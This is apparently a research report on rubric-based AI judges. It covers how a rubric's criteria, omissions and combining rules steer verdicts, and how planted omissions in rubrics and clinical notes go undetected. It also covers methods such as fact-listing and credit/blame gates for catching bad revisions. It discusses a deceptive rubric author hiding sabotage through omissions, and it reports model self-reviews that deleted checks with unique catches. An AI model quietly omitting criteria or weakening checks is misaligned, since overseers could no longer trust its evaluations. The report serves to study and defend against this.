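Asgari and colleagues came closer to this report's setting by having Claude Opus 5.5 write rubrics for two weaker judges, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. They invented 12 cloud-computing systems, each with two planted security problems, and prepared reports like those an automated inspector might write. Each system had two correct reports and four with a single flaw: a missed problem, an invented one, a problem attributed to the wrong resource or an exaggerated impact. In total, there were 24 correct reports and 48 flawed ones. The judge saw a full inventory of the system, the report and a checklist, and a report had to pass every check.

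The researchers wrote six checks per system by hand, and Opus wrote twelve from the inventory alone. Sonnet passed 23 of the 24 correct reports (about 96%) with the hand-written checks and one (about 4%) with Opus's. Every flawed report failed under both checklists. Changing the judge made little difference. Across Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, the pass rate for correct reports was between 96% and 100% with the hand-written checks and between 0% and 4% with the generated ones.

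Opus's checks failed correct reports because they required things the task did not, such as a recommendation to turn off anonymous access. The comparison between the two authors was unfair because the researchers wrote their checks knowing which flaws they had planted. All the judges came from one developer, and judges from other developers might have agreed less. But the experiment makes a good case for the narrower claim that the content of the checks decided the verdicts, whichever of the three models applied them.

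Asgari and colleagues also shortened the hand-written checklist, which is a small experiment in omission:

| Hand-written checks per system | Flawed reports caught | Correct reports passed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 95.8% |
| 4 | 74.0% | 95.8% |
| 2 | 52.1% | 95.8% |

Sonnet did not compensate for the missing checks, even though the inventory it was given contained everything it needed. Correct reports fared the same as before, so looking only at them would not have revealed the problem. When the researchers gave Sonnet no checklist and asked only whether the report was correct, it passed every report that had missed a security problem. Haiku passed 83% of those reports and Opus 75%. Judges that can see the relevant facts may still not check for completeness unless a criterion requires it, which makes omitting checks a more serious threat than it would be with a careful human expert as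 judge.

The choice of judge mattered much more when the rubric was vague. The researchers tried a generic 1-to-5 scale for qualities such as completeness, and passed a report only if it scored 5 on all of them. With this rubric, Haiku passed 12.5% of correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. A rubric's author therefore has the most control over the verdict when the criteria are specific, as most guides recommend.

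Changing only the rule for combining checks had a large effect. In a related test, Opus wrote rubrics with about eight checks per system, and these passed only 5.6% of 36 correct reports. When the researchers kept the judge's answers but allowed each report to fail one check, the pass rate rose to 69.4%. Three rounds of rewording by a model had left the pass rate unchanged.

Simple arithmetic explains why all-must-pass is so sensitive. If a rubric has ten checks and each wrongly fails 5% of correct outputs independently of the others, the share that passes is

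$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

so 40% of correct outputs fail, although no single check looks unreasonable. Allowing one failure has a cost, because it lets through any flawed output that only one check would have caught. Since the rule matters this much, it makes sense for somebody other than the rubric's author to choose it.

The effect also appeared on outputs that people had labeled, but its size varied. One collection contained answers and summaries that annotators had marked as faithful or unfaithful to a source text. Sonnet passed 81% of the faithful ones without a checklist, but only 41% with ten general checks that Opus had written. When Sonnet was given the same ten checks as a paragraph and asked for one overall verdict, it passed 75%, apparently because one borderline failure no longer decided the outcome. On a collection of conversation summaries, the ten checks lowered the pass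 rate for accurate summaries from 91% to 77%.

### Judges that do not follow the criterion

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, September 2026) suggests that judges are less obedient than the results above imply. The researchers used 1,000 HealthBench conversations with answers from two small models, Gemma and LLaMA. They had another model rewrite criteria to mean the reverse, and checked the rewritten versions by hand. Because the answers stayed the same, they expected the judge to change its verdict every time. It did so in 16.8% of cases for Gemma's answers and 32.2% for LLaMA's.

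These figures need careful reading because the only judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that is old by current standards. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately various judges apply a single criterion. It used balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy on criteria that an output meets and on criteria that it does not, so guessing scores 50%. On the easier cases, Qwen2.5-7B scored about 65%, while two strong open models, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, scored about 90%.

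Qwen2.5-7B was also bad at detecting changes in the answers. Bagaria and colleagues ran a second test with 493 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was written to satisfy a criterion and the other to violate it. The judge told them apart correctly in 37.7% of pairs and got them the wrong way round in 17.8%. These results look more like poor comprehension than strong preferences overriding the rubric.

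Most of the unchanged verdicts were "not met" for both the criterion and its reverse, a result that occurred in 82.4% of all pairs for Gemma and 64.7% for LLaMA. These two verdicts can both be correct. An answer that never mentions blood pressure tablets fails a criterion that asks for advice to keep taking them and also one that asks for advice to stop. Some of the apparent disobedience may therefore have been accurate judging, depending on how the rewriting model reversed each criterion.

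Better judges also fail to follow the rubric, although less often. On Pan and colleagues' hard cases, where several strong models had disagreed, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 56%, hardly better than guessing, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 83%. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reports a test in which researchers reversed the numbers on a rating scale but kept the meaning of each level. After they converted the scores back, a judge that followed the rubric perfectly would have given the same ratings as before, apart from random variation. Across 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, they found no judge that was fully immune to the renumbering.

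A judge's verdict on one criterion can also shift depending on which others it grades at the same time, according to *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026). Asgari and colleagues saw little of this with Claude models. Moving a criterion into a shorter or longer list changed 2.1% to 3.5% of verdicts, and rerunning the same list changed up to 3.2%.

Zhang and colleagues give examples of judges departing from a good rubric. One judge noted that a response had failed an essential requirement to supply complete code, but chose it anyway because its explanation was better. In another case, both responses met every criterion, and the judge broke the tie by considering healthy habits, which were not in the rubric.

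### What an author can still control

A judge's mistakes weaken an author's control, and a small extension of the earlier formula shows by how much. Suppose a judge credits criterion $j$ with probability $t_j$ when an output meets it and with probability $f_j$ when the output does not. If output A meets the criterion and output B does not, the criterion adds $w_j(t_j - f_j)$ to A's expected lead, instead of the full $w_j$. Balanced accuracy is $\beta_j = (t_j + 1 - f_j)/2$, so $t_j - f_j = 2\beta_j - 1$, and A's expected lead over B becomes

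$$E[G] = \sum_j w_j\,(2\beta_j - 1)(a_j - b_j)$$

At a balanced accuracy of 90%, a criterion keeps 80% of its nominal effect. At 65%, it keeps only 30%.

In the fever example, dropping the criterion for the warning sign turned A's lead of 1 point into a deficit of 2. If the judge is right 65% of the time on each criterion, A's expected lead would go from 0.3 to −0.6. The edit still reverses the expected order, but random errors will often hide the change on a single pair of outputs. Over hundreds of tasks, those errors mostly cancel out, leaving the effect of the edit. An unreliable judge therefore limits an author's control over individual verdicts much more than over a comparison between two models. This assumes the judge errs equally often on both models' outputs. If its mistakes favor one model's style, they add a bias that may help or hinder the author.

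The formula also shows that a listed criterion can have little effect. If a judge applies most criteria well but is close to guessing on the important one, the result is similar to giving that criterion a very low weight. Reading the rubric won't reveal this, so a reviewer would need to test the judge on that criterion with outputs that clearly meet it and outputs that clearly do not.

A judge that disobeys its rubric gives little protection against an author who leaves criteria out. It may do some good by accident when it ignores a bad criterion, but it would have to supply a missing one itself, which Sonnet failed to do.

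An author may also be able to predict some of a judge's errors. Bagaria and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the text of a criterion alone, without the answer. Its balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88%. Some of this predictability does not come from judge error, because certain criteria are harder to meet and their wording reflects that. Still, if verdicts are this predictable, an author could guess fairly well which criteria most outputs will pass without seeing any of them.

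Most of these experiments show only how the rubric influences the judge. Bagaria and colleagues deliberately reversed criteria, but any attentive reader would notice that, so their test measures whether the judge obeys the rubric and provides little evidence about whether sabotage could be hidden. The shortened checklist of Asgari and colleagues is more relevant to sabotage because it removes sound criteria and still looks reasonable, although nobody chose the deletions to help a particular model.

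The closest match is *When Rubrics Backfire*, a workshop paper by Ding and others that Asgari and colleagues summarize. In that work, rubric edits that preserved the criteria and passed standard validation shifted a judge's preferences in target domains by up to 27.9%, and the shift carried over into models aligned using that judge. A saboteur's edits would also have to affect particular domains and pass the usual validation. However, the researchers made their edits openly, so the result shows that such edits exist but not whether a model would look for them.

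### When a model trains on the rubric

When a rubric is used in training, its author's choices affect the model's future outputs, and the effect can be large. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts with model-generated rubrics. In one run the judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which applied the criteria fairly accurately. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. The three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without them.

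The judges and the answers were the same in both comparisons, so the rubric accounts for the reversal. Without rubrics, the judges rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for an explanation in the rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about being correct or avoiding something undesirable carried only 8.6%. During training, answers went from meeting 27.6% of the first group to meeting 42.5%, but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% on the second. The answers also became longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones.

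A better judge reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training, overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it fell by 0.95 and 0.31.

There is reason to doubt that the trained model got worse. In the run with the better judge, its HealthBench score kept rising until the end, and the judges without rubrics may overvalue brevity. Because Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting once and did not train on a differently balanced set of rubrics, they could not show that the imbalance caused the losses. Tkachenko and colleagues did compare rubric sources in training, and a small Qwen model trained on their rubrics did 4.5% better on HealthBench than one trained on rubrics from the next best generator. The difference is modest, but both generators were meant to produce good rubrics.

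The imbalance itself would be poor evidence of bad faith. When Mahmoud and colleagues sorted HealthBench's physician-written criteria the same way, those that reward an answer for containing something carried 76.1% of the weight. It is easier to list what a good answer should include than all the ways it could go wrong, so an honest author could easily produce the same gap as a dishonest one.

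## Planted omissions: what reviewing models and people find

A reviewer can challenge any criterion or weight that is written down. But if the fever rubric has no criterion for the warning sign, the reviewer will raise the omission only if something else brings the warning sign to mind.

### Why a reviewer cannot certify that a list is complete

Chen and colleagues turned this observation into an argument that assumes a very capable reviewer, one that can take any criterion it thinks of and tell without error whether the task requires it. Let $\hat{S}$ be the rubric's list and $S^*$ the set of criteria the task requires. The reviewer can then find everything in $\hat{S}$ that is not in $S^*$ by asking one question per listed criterion.

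Now take two possibilities. In one, the task requires only what is on the list. In the other, it also requires the warning sign. Calling the two sets of required criteria $S_1^*$ and $S_2^*$, they agree about everything on the list and differ outside it:

$$S_1^* \cap \hat{S} = S_2^* \cap \hat{S}, \qquad S_1^* \setminus \hat{S} \neq S_2^* \setminus \hat{S}$$

The reviewer gets the same answers about the listed criteria whichever possibility is true. Only a question about the warning sign would distinguish the two possibilities, and a reviewer who can ask it has already thought of the missing criterion. Finding one gap also doesn't show whether there are others. To certify that nothing is missing, the reviewer would have to ask about every possible criterion, and there is no limit to those. Looking for omissions therefore means repeating the author's work of deciding what the rubric should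 include.

The argument shows that a reviewer, whether a person or a model, cannot certify that a rubric is complete, but reviewers may still often notice particular gaps. The argument also assumes that the reviewer has no coverage certificate, meaning outside information about how many items the rubric should have or what topics it should cover. A hospital that requires every rubric about medicines to address dose, interactions and warning signs gives its reviewers a partial certificate, because they can see when one of those headings is empty. The certificate doesn't supply the missing criterion or show whether an entry under a heading is strong enough, and it provides little assurance if the rubric's author wrote it.

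Another exception is a task where a short rule determines the whole list. In one of their tasks, Chen and colleagues asked models to pick out every word with a simple property, such as a double letter, from a list of 15. They scored the results with F1, which falls when right items are missing or wrong ones are included. GPT-5.1 scored 0.673 when it answered immediately and 0.976 when it reasoned first, about the same as when it judged the words one at a time. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 0.881 to 0.964 with reasoning, which lets a model apply the rule to each word in turn.

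Reasoning helped less reliably when the models had to write tests for a program from a prose description, where no such rule exists. With reasoning, Opus improved from 0.650 to 0.864, while GPT-5.1 fell from 0.558 to 0.477, a drop that could be chance. Rubrics for open-ended work look more like this task, since no rule generates everything that good advice about a fever must contain. These experiments also tested only how well models write a list, so they don't show how much reasoning helps a reviewer check someone else's.

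### Planted gaps in short lists

To test how well a model reviews answer keys, Chen and colleagues took 240 word meanings from WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms, and showed the model a proposed key for each. One version of the key was correct, another had two wrong words added, and a third had two correct words deleted. The model had to say which words to remove and which to add.

| Reviewing model | Wrong words removed | Deleted words restored | Needless additions per correct key |
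|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 5.46 |

The two smaller models caught wrong words about six to seven times as often as deleted ones. For the largest model the ratio was only 2.3, but largely because it was guessing. It proposed nearly five times as many additions to keys that were already complete.

GPT-5.1 looked much more even-handed until Chen and colleagues corrected for the same tendency to propose changes to correct lists. On the word lists with a simple rule, it caught 94% of the planted wrong words and 64% of the planted deletions, but it also proposed removals on 64% of the correct lists and additions on 54% of them. Its detection rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by 30 percentage points for wrong words and by 9 points for deletions, and the 9-point difference was not distinguishable from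 zero. On the synonyms, it proposed additions to complete keys more often than it restored missing words. The word-list result is more surprising, because GPT-5.1 could see all 15 candidates and the rule.

A review process that mostly deletes things will not fill gaps, however many rounds it runs. Chen and colleagues saw signs of this in a system that had produced 43,227 school assessment items and used a model to criticize the drafted answer keys. Wrong inclusions fell from round to round while omissions rose, and among failed items, omissions outnumbered wrong inclusions by 316 to 33. The model that sorted these errors gave the same result for only a quarter of its failing verdicts on a second run, so it is more believable that omissions were more common than that the ratio was exactly this large.

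Once grading begins, omissions from a rubric may also be noticed less often than omissions from an answer key. Someone whose right answer is missing from the key gets marked wrong and may complain. A missing criterion instead gives deficient outputs higher scores than they deserve, and their producers have no reason to object.

Models can make mistakes in identifying omissions even when they have the complete version for comparison. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on this task. Each model saw a poem, a sequence of numbers or a set of changes to a program, followed by a copy with about a tenth of the lines or numbers removed, and had to list what was missing. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged an F1 score of 71.2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning averaged 69.6%.

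When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the program changes, compared with 29.0% to 73.5% when lines were missing. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because a line about Hogwarts stands out in a poem far more than a superfluous criterion would in a rubric. Putting a visible marker at each gap raised scores by 35.7% on average. Fu and colleagues suspect that models miss omissions because the attention mechanism, which looks up relevant passages in the input, has nothing to look up where a passage was deleted.

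All of these models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Ordinary software that compares two texts would find every missing line. The models did worse when fewer lines were missing, which still seems relevant to rubrics. A sabotaged rubric might lack only one criterion, and its reviewer would have no complete copy to compare it with.

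### Missing facts in clinical notes

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studied a task closer to rubric review. AI scribes draft a doctor's note from a consultation, and a second model often checks the note against the transcript. Because the note rewords and condenses everything, the checker can't find missing information by comparing lines of text.

The researchers first needed notes with known omissions. They could not use clinicians' notes as written, because all 98 they audited differed from their transcripts in a material way. They corrected those notes, then made versions with one fact removed, added or altered. Removing a fact was difficult because clinical notes repeat information. When the researchers tried to remove every trace of a fact, 44% of the attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact remained elsewhere in the note or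 the note no longer read naturally. The main evaluation had 293 notes with an omission, 202 with added or altered content and 112 complete notes.

The study tested eight judge designs, covering every combination of three choices: checking accuracy alone or accuracy and completeness, giving a yes/no answer or a score out of 10, and asking once or eight times. The main measure was how often a judge scored the flawed note below its complete version, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

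In practice, a checker sees one note and has no complete version to compare it with. The design that scored best on omissions flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete notes, a difference no larger than chance would produce. Two of the yes-or-no designs flagged over 40% of the notes with omissions, but they also flagged about 32% of the complete ones.

Rewording the prompt helped a little. When Fox and colleagues explicitly told one commercial judge to report significant omissions, it flagged 25.6% of the notes that had one, up from 13.1%, but it also wrongly flagged 12.1% of complete notes. They also had an optimizer repeatedly rewrite the prompts based on past mistakes, but the improvements vanished on notes it had not seen. The choice of model mattered more. With one of the eight original prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 19.9% of notes with omissions and only 2.1%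 of complete ones. It too was much better at spotting added or altered content than omissions.

The best of the eight designs scored higher when the missing fact was critical (0.683) than when it was peripheral (0.568), which is somewhat reassuring. But Fox and colleagues did not pick facts whose absence a judge would be likely to overlook, so an omission chosen to escape notice could be harder to find.

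### Listing the facts first

Detection improved when the researchers asked about specific facts instead of asking whether anything was missing. One model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. Another model drops unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance. The judge then decides, for each of about 38 facts, whether the note contains it, and the system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

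A second version puts the same steps into a single prompt. The optimizer produced this prompt during one of its unsuccessful searches, when the judge could not reason before answering. The prompt began to work when Fox and colleagues later let the judge reason at length.

| Method | Flagged among notes with an omission | Flagged among notes with a critical omission | Flagged among complete notes | Cost per note |
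|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate list, then a verdict on each fact | 24.6% | 39.7% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
| Same steps in one prompt | 36.9% | 58.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |

Both methods still miss most omissions. When the more expensive one flags an omission, it names the missing fact, such as an allergy to clindamycin, while the cheaper one returns only a score below 10.

Giving the judge the list of facts accounts for about a third of the improvement. On 131 omissions held out from the optimizer, an ordinary judge scored 0.570 on the paired measure. It scored 0.634 when it had the list but gave one overall score, and a simpler version of the pipeline, with a separate verdict on each fact, scored 0.786. How the system used those verdicts also mattered. When it averaged them, one missing fact among 38 barely changed the result, and it caught 7.6% of the omissions at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. Flagging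 a note for any missing critical fact caught 20.6% at the same rate. This is a reason to act on a single serious gap in a rubric and ignore any overall percentage of coverage.

Fox and colleagues removed a fact's main statement from 57 notes but left a restatement elsewhere in each note, usually under another heading. The method with a separate list caught none of these omissions, and the single prompt caught four. Such omissions do less harm, since a careful reader can still find the fact. The method with a separate list was also worse than all eight original designs at detecting added or altered content, so it would have to run alongside a judge that checks accuracy.

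The test may have favored the method, because the researchers built the benchmark by listing facts from transcripts with the same model that later listed them for the pipeline. Two results count against this. A cruder procedure with different prompts, in which the judge extracted its own facts, scored 0.801 on the same pairs. A physician who did not know which system had said what also sided with the pipeline on all ten disagreements they were shown, although this physician was one of the study's authors.

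The rates changed a lot on notes from real commercial scribes. The separate-list method flagged 51.7% of 87 notes with a verified omission, but also 22.4% of 174 notes in which an earlier audit had found nothing wrong. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2% of the same two groups. Some of those false alarms were probably real omissions that the audit had missed. After the researchers reset the single prompt's threshold on these notes, it flagged 32.2% and 5.2%. Anyone using the method would need to measure its false alarms on their own material first.

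### Checking a rubric against a source document

The same procedure works for a rubric when the task starts from a document. Suppose a chatbot has to rewrite a hospital discharge letter in plain language for the patient, a woman who has had a blood clot in her lung. The rubric's four criteria are that the output should explain the diagnosis, give the name and dose of the new medicine, give the date of the follow-up appointment, and be clear and under 300 words. All four are sensible, and a reviewer who reads only the rubric could easily approve it.

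A different model or a person now lists the facts in the letter and rates their importance without seeing the rubric. For each fact, the checker then looks for a criterion that an output would fail by leaving that fact out.

| Fact in the letter | Importance | Criterion that an output would fail by leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| She had a blood clot in her lung | Critical | Explains the diagnosis |
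| She must take a blood thinner twice a day | Critical | Gives the medicine's name and dose |
| She must stop taking ibuprofen | Critical | None |
| She should go to hospital if she has bleeding that does not stop | Critical | None |
| She has a clinic appointment in three months | Supporting | Gives the date of the appointment |
| She slept well on the ward | Peripheral | None |

The two critical facts without a criterion are the gaps. A fairly weak model can find them without medical knowledge, because the letter supplied the candidates. Someone still has to decide which facts are critical, and a dishonest author should have no say in that. When Fox and colleagues extended their rule to supporting facts, it caught 59.0% of the notes with an omission but also flagged 35.7% of complete notes. The false-alarm rate could be higher for rubrics, which may leave out even more than notes do.

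The wording of the check matters too. If the rubric also had a criterion such as "covers the important instructions", a checker who asked only whether the rubric deals with ibuprofen might say that it does, even though a judge applying that criterion might pass an output that never mentions ibuprofen. Asking which criterion that output would fail makes this mistake less likely.

None of these studies measured how well the method works on rubrics. If 50 of 1,000 rubrics lacked a critical criterion, and the rates for critical omissions in the constructed notes carried over, the separate-list method would find about 20 of the 50 and raise about 25 false alarms. The single prompt would find about 29 and raise about 59 false alarms. Reading the flagged rubrics seems manageable for a human expert, but about 21 or 30 faulty rubrics would remain in use, depending on the method.

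Many tasks have no source document. For the question about a child's fever, a checker can list the three things the parent asked and confirm that the rubric covers them. The warning sign is not among them, because the parent did not know to ask about it. Without a document, candidate criteria have to come from the checker's own knowledge, and the argument about unnamed candidates also applies here. Sometimes a published guideline or a worked solution can replace the document. Otherwise someone else, perhaps a rival author, has to name the missing criterion, or the checker has to detect the gap from how the rubric scores outputs. Chen and colleagues did something similar with program tests, discarding any that rejected a solution known to be correct.

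### What people find

One experiment suggests that people do not have the same trouble as models. In 2025 Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians removed them before sending the replies, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 of the participants did not deal with the errors adequately, which means 5 to 7 of the 20 (25% to 35%) did. Fox and colleagues, citing the same experiment, say that the physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors.

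Fox and colleagues take this as a sign that the weakness for omissions is specific to model judges rather than common to all reviewers. The evidence for that is thin. The four faulty drafts were divided between two kinds of error, so at most three can have contained omissions. The physicians also missed most errors of both kinds, so any difference between the two would be hard to detect. People did better under better conditions in two other studies that Fox and colleagues cite. In one, clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. In the other, twelve radiologists found an average of 61.8% of missing words, which is an easier task because the rest of the sentence shows that something is missing.

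Older research found people much less alert to gaps. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied diagrams that engineers use to organize the ways a system can fail. They varied which branches people saw in a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. According to the abstract, people were "quite insensitive" to what had been left out. When branches are removed, people should move their probability to the branch for all other causes. A follow-up study, *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994), confirms that people move too little of it there, as if the causes they were shown were nearly all the causes there are.

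Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people considered a cause more important when the diagram split it into two branches. Similarly, a rubric that lists completeness three times in different words may make its reviewer consider completeness more important, when the reviewer should recognize the repetition as padding. The repetition is visible, and Chen and colleagues' argument gives no reason to expect the reviewer to miss it.

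The two experiments are easier to reconcile than they first seem, partly because they measured different things. Biro and colleagues compared omissions with other errors. In the fault-tree studies, people estimated how much the diagram left out, but the results include no comparable rate for false branches, so they cannot show that people are worse at detecting omissions than other mistakes. The people also had different knowledge to draw on. A physician answering a patient could have written the reply and knows roughly what it should contain, so they can check for missing instructions against that expectation. Someone looking at a fault tree has only the diagram and whatever else comes to mind about cars.

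The underestimate seems to arise mainly because people fail to think of the missing causes. The 1994 study tested this explanation and two others: that people are unsure which branch a cause belongs to, and that they trust the diagram because of who seems to have made it. It identified the failure to think of causes as a broad threat to such estimates and found that uncertainty about categories could add to it.

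A person reviewing a rubric outside their field is in the second position, and probably a worse one, since most people know more about cars that won't start than about drug interactions. Their approval is decent evidence that the listed criteria make sense, but very weak evidence that the list is complete. If the reviewer knows the subject, it would be sensible to have them write down what a good output needs before they open the rubric, so that the author's list can't shape theirs. A reviewer who doesn't know the subject would do better to find a guideline, a worked answer or a specialist to make that first list, because rereading the rubric will bring up the same criteria.

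## Testing a rubric on outputs whose verdict is known

A checker can notice that a bad output has passed without ever thinking of the criterion the rubric is missing. Suppose a doctor has marked an answer about a child's fever as unacceptable because it leaves out a warning sign. If the rubric has no criterion for that warning sign, the answer can still get full marks. The score contradicts the doctor's label, so the checker knows something is wrong with the rubric, even if its criteria look sensible.

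Such a test should report both the share of correct outputs that pass and the share of flawed outputs that fail, because a single accuracy figure can make a useless rubric look good. Opus's eight-check draft for Asgari and colleagues passed only 5.6% of correct reports and failed 98.6% of flawed ones. Its accuracy would be 89% on a test set where nine outputs in ten are flawed, but 52% on a balanced set, about as good as guessing at random.

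### What self-review did to a good rubric

Asgari and colleagues improved that draft by showing 36 reports to Opus, each labeled only as pass or fail, alongside the judge's verdicts. Opus worked out from the disagreements between the labels and the verdicts that advice on fixing the security problems was optional. The revised rubric passed about 83% of correct reports and failed every flawed one. It also had a new, open-ended check for whether the report mentioned every other weakness in the system's inventory.

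To test whether a rubric could catch an omission that nobody had anticipated, the researchers added one real weakness to the inventory of each of the 12 systems, so that a previously correct report now left something out. The open-ended check caught all 12 of these reports. Models then reviewed the rubric for four rounds. They saw only the original inventories and were told to look for ambiguity, gaps and flaws that no check would catch.

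| Reviewing model | What became of the open-ended check | Unanticipated omissions caught after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, two runs | Deleted for nearly every system | 25% and 8% |
| Sonnet | Rewritten as a closed list of expected items | 25% |
| Haiku | Kept, but with the expected answer written into it for several systems | 67% |
| Opus, with the number of checks fixed | No longer present for any system | 17% |
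| Opus, allowed only to delete or merge checks | Kept | 100% |

The flawed reports that these reviews stopped catching all had omissions that nobody had anticipated. The other 60 flawed reports still failed under the rubrics, so a test set of only anticipated flaws would have shown no damage.

Nobody had asked the models to weaken anything. Opus said it deleted one check because the check was vague and its example hinted at credential weaknesses that did not exist. This was a fair criticism given the inventory Opus had, but such a weakness did exist in the version of the inventory that Opus had not seen. A dishonest reviser could leave the same note, and a person reading it would have no reason to object.

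Self-review also made rubrics too strict. When Opus revised the researchers' hand-written rubric, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6% in one run and 11% in the other, mostly because Opus had added requirements that reports explain how to fix the problems. The revised rubric failed almost every report, which is the only reason the share of unanticipated omissions it caught rose from 0% to 92%. Testing it only on flawed reports would have made the revision look like a great improvement.

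The same thing happened on the answers and summaries that annotators had marked as faithful or unfaithful. Showing Opus some of the labels raised the pass rate for faithful responses from 43% to 71%, and one round of self-review lowered it to 46%. The rubric written with the labels allowed errors in minor details, and the review removed that allowance.

Tests written by the same model did not expose the mistake in its rubric. Before the self-review experiments, the researchers had tried to repair the first draft by having the model write 72 test reports and the verdict each should get. A judge applied the rubric to these reports, and the model revised the rubric wherever the judge's verdict differed from the intended one. The verdicts matched on 71 or 72 of the 72 reports in every round, but the rubric passed no more of the real correct reports than before. The model had included advice on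 fixes in every test report it meant to pass, so its tests contained the same mistake as its rubric. A deceptive author could just as easily write tests that match its rubric, so agreement between the two is almost worthless as evidence that the rubric is sound.

### Credit, blame and unique catches

A labeled set can also show which criteria are responsible for a rubric's good and bad verdicts. Asgari and colleagues measure this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the contributors. Counting how often each criterion fails an output is a poor measure, because three criteria that all fail the same flawed output would each get full credit for catching it.

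Take an all-must-pass rubric, and let $F_i$ be the set of checks that output $i$ fails. Imagine adding the checks to an empty rubric one at a time, in random order. The verdict changes from pass to fail when the first member of $F_i$ arrives. Each member is equally likely to come first, so each gets a share of $1/|F_i|$. A check's credit is the sum of its shares over flawed outputs, and its blame is the sum over correct ones:

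$$C_j=\sum_{\substack{i\ \text{flawed}\\ j\in F_i}}\frac{1}{|F_i|},\qquad B_j=\sum_{\substack{i\ \text{correct}\\ j\in F_i}}\frac{1}{|F_i|}$$

A check has a unique catch when it is the only one that fails a flawed output. The researchers illustrate all this with four checks, A to D, and five outputs:

| Output | Correct verdict | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fail | 1 | | | |
| 2 | Fail | 1/2 | 1/2 | | |
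| 3 | Fail | | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | Pass | | | | 1 |
| 5 | Pass | | | | |
| **Credit** | | 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| **Blame** | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Unique catches** | | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The credits add up to the three flawed outputs caught, and the blame adds up to the one correct output that failed. Deleting A would let output 1 through. Deleting B or C alone changes no verdict, because another check fails the same outputs. Deleting D lets the correct output 4 pass without letting any flawed output through, so D is the one to remove. The calculation needs no further grading, since the judge has already answered every check.

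The self-reviews were destructive. Over 12 series of revisions, the models deleted 186 checks, of which 78 had a unique catch and only two carried any blame. If the reviewers had been picking out bad checks, more of the deleted checks should have carried blame than had a unique catch.

Each check's credit depends on which other checks are present. Deleting either B or C alone is safe, but deleting both leaves D as the only check that fails output 3, so a checker has to recalculate the credits after every change. A credit of zero may mean that the check is useless or that the labeled set contains no example of the flaw it is meant to catch.

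An omission would appear in this table as a flawed output with an empty row. This shows that the rubric lacks something, but a person still has to work out what. The simple formula holds only for all-must-pass rubrics. With a weighted sum, a checker can get similar information by removing one criterion at a time, recomputing the scores and seeing which labeled outputs change rank.

### Four gates for accepting a revision

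Asgari and colleagues then used the labels to decide which revisions to accept. They compared four acceptance rules, which they call gates, on ten series of revisions. The results below come from eight systems. On those systems, the hand-written rubric initially passed 95.8% of correct reports, and the rubric improved with labels initially caught every unanticipated omission.

| Gate | Rule | Correct reports passed, starting from the hand-written rubric | Unanticipated omissions caught, starting from the label-taught rubric |
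|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | Accept a whole revision only if results on four other systems hardly worsen | 95.8%, but 70.8% in one series | 100% |
| Provenance | Freeze checks that came from people or labels, and block new checks that fail more than half of all reports | 83.3% in the series that exposed its weakness | 100% |
| Credit and blame | Block deletions that lose a unique catch, additions that carry blame, and rewrites that do either kind of harm | 83.3% to 100% | 25% to 50% |
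| Credit and blame, plus provenance | Apply both sets of rules | 91.7% to 95.8% | 100% |

The regression gate did not catch a revision that changed no verdicts on the four systems the gate tested and caused harm only on the others. The provenance gate let through new checks that failed a minority of reports, because it used no labels that could have shown that those reports were correct.

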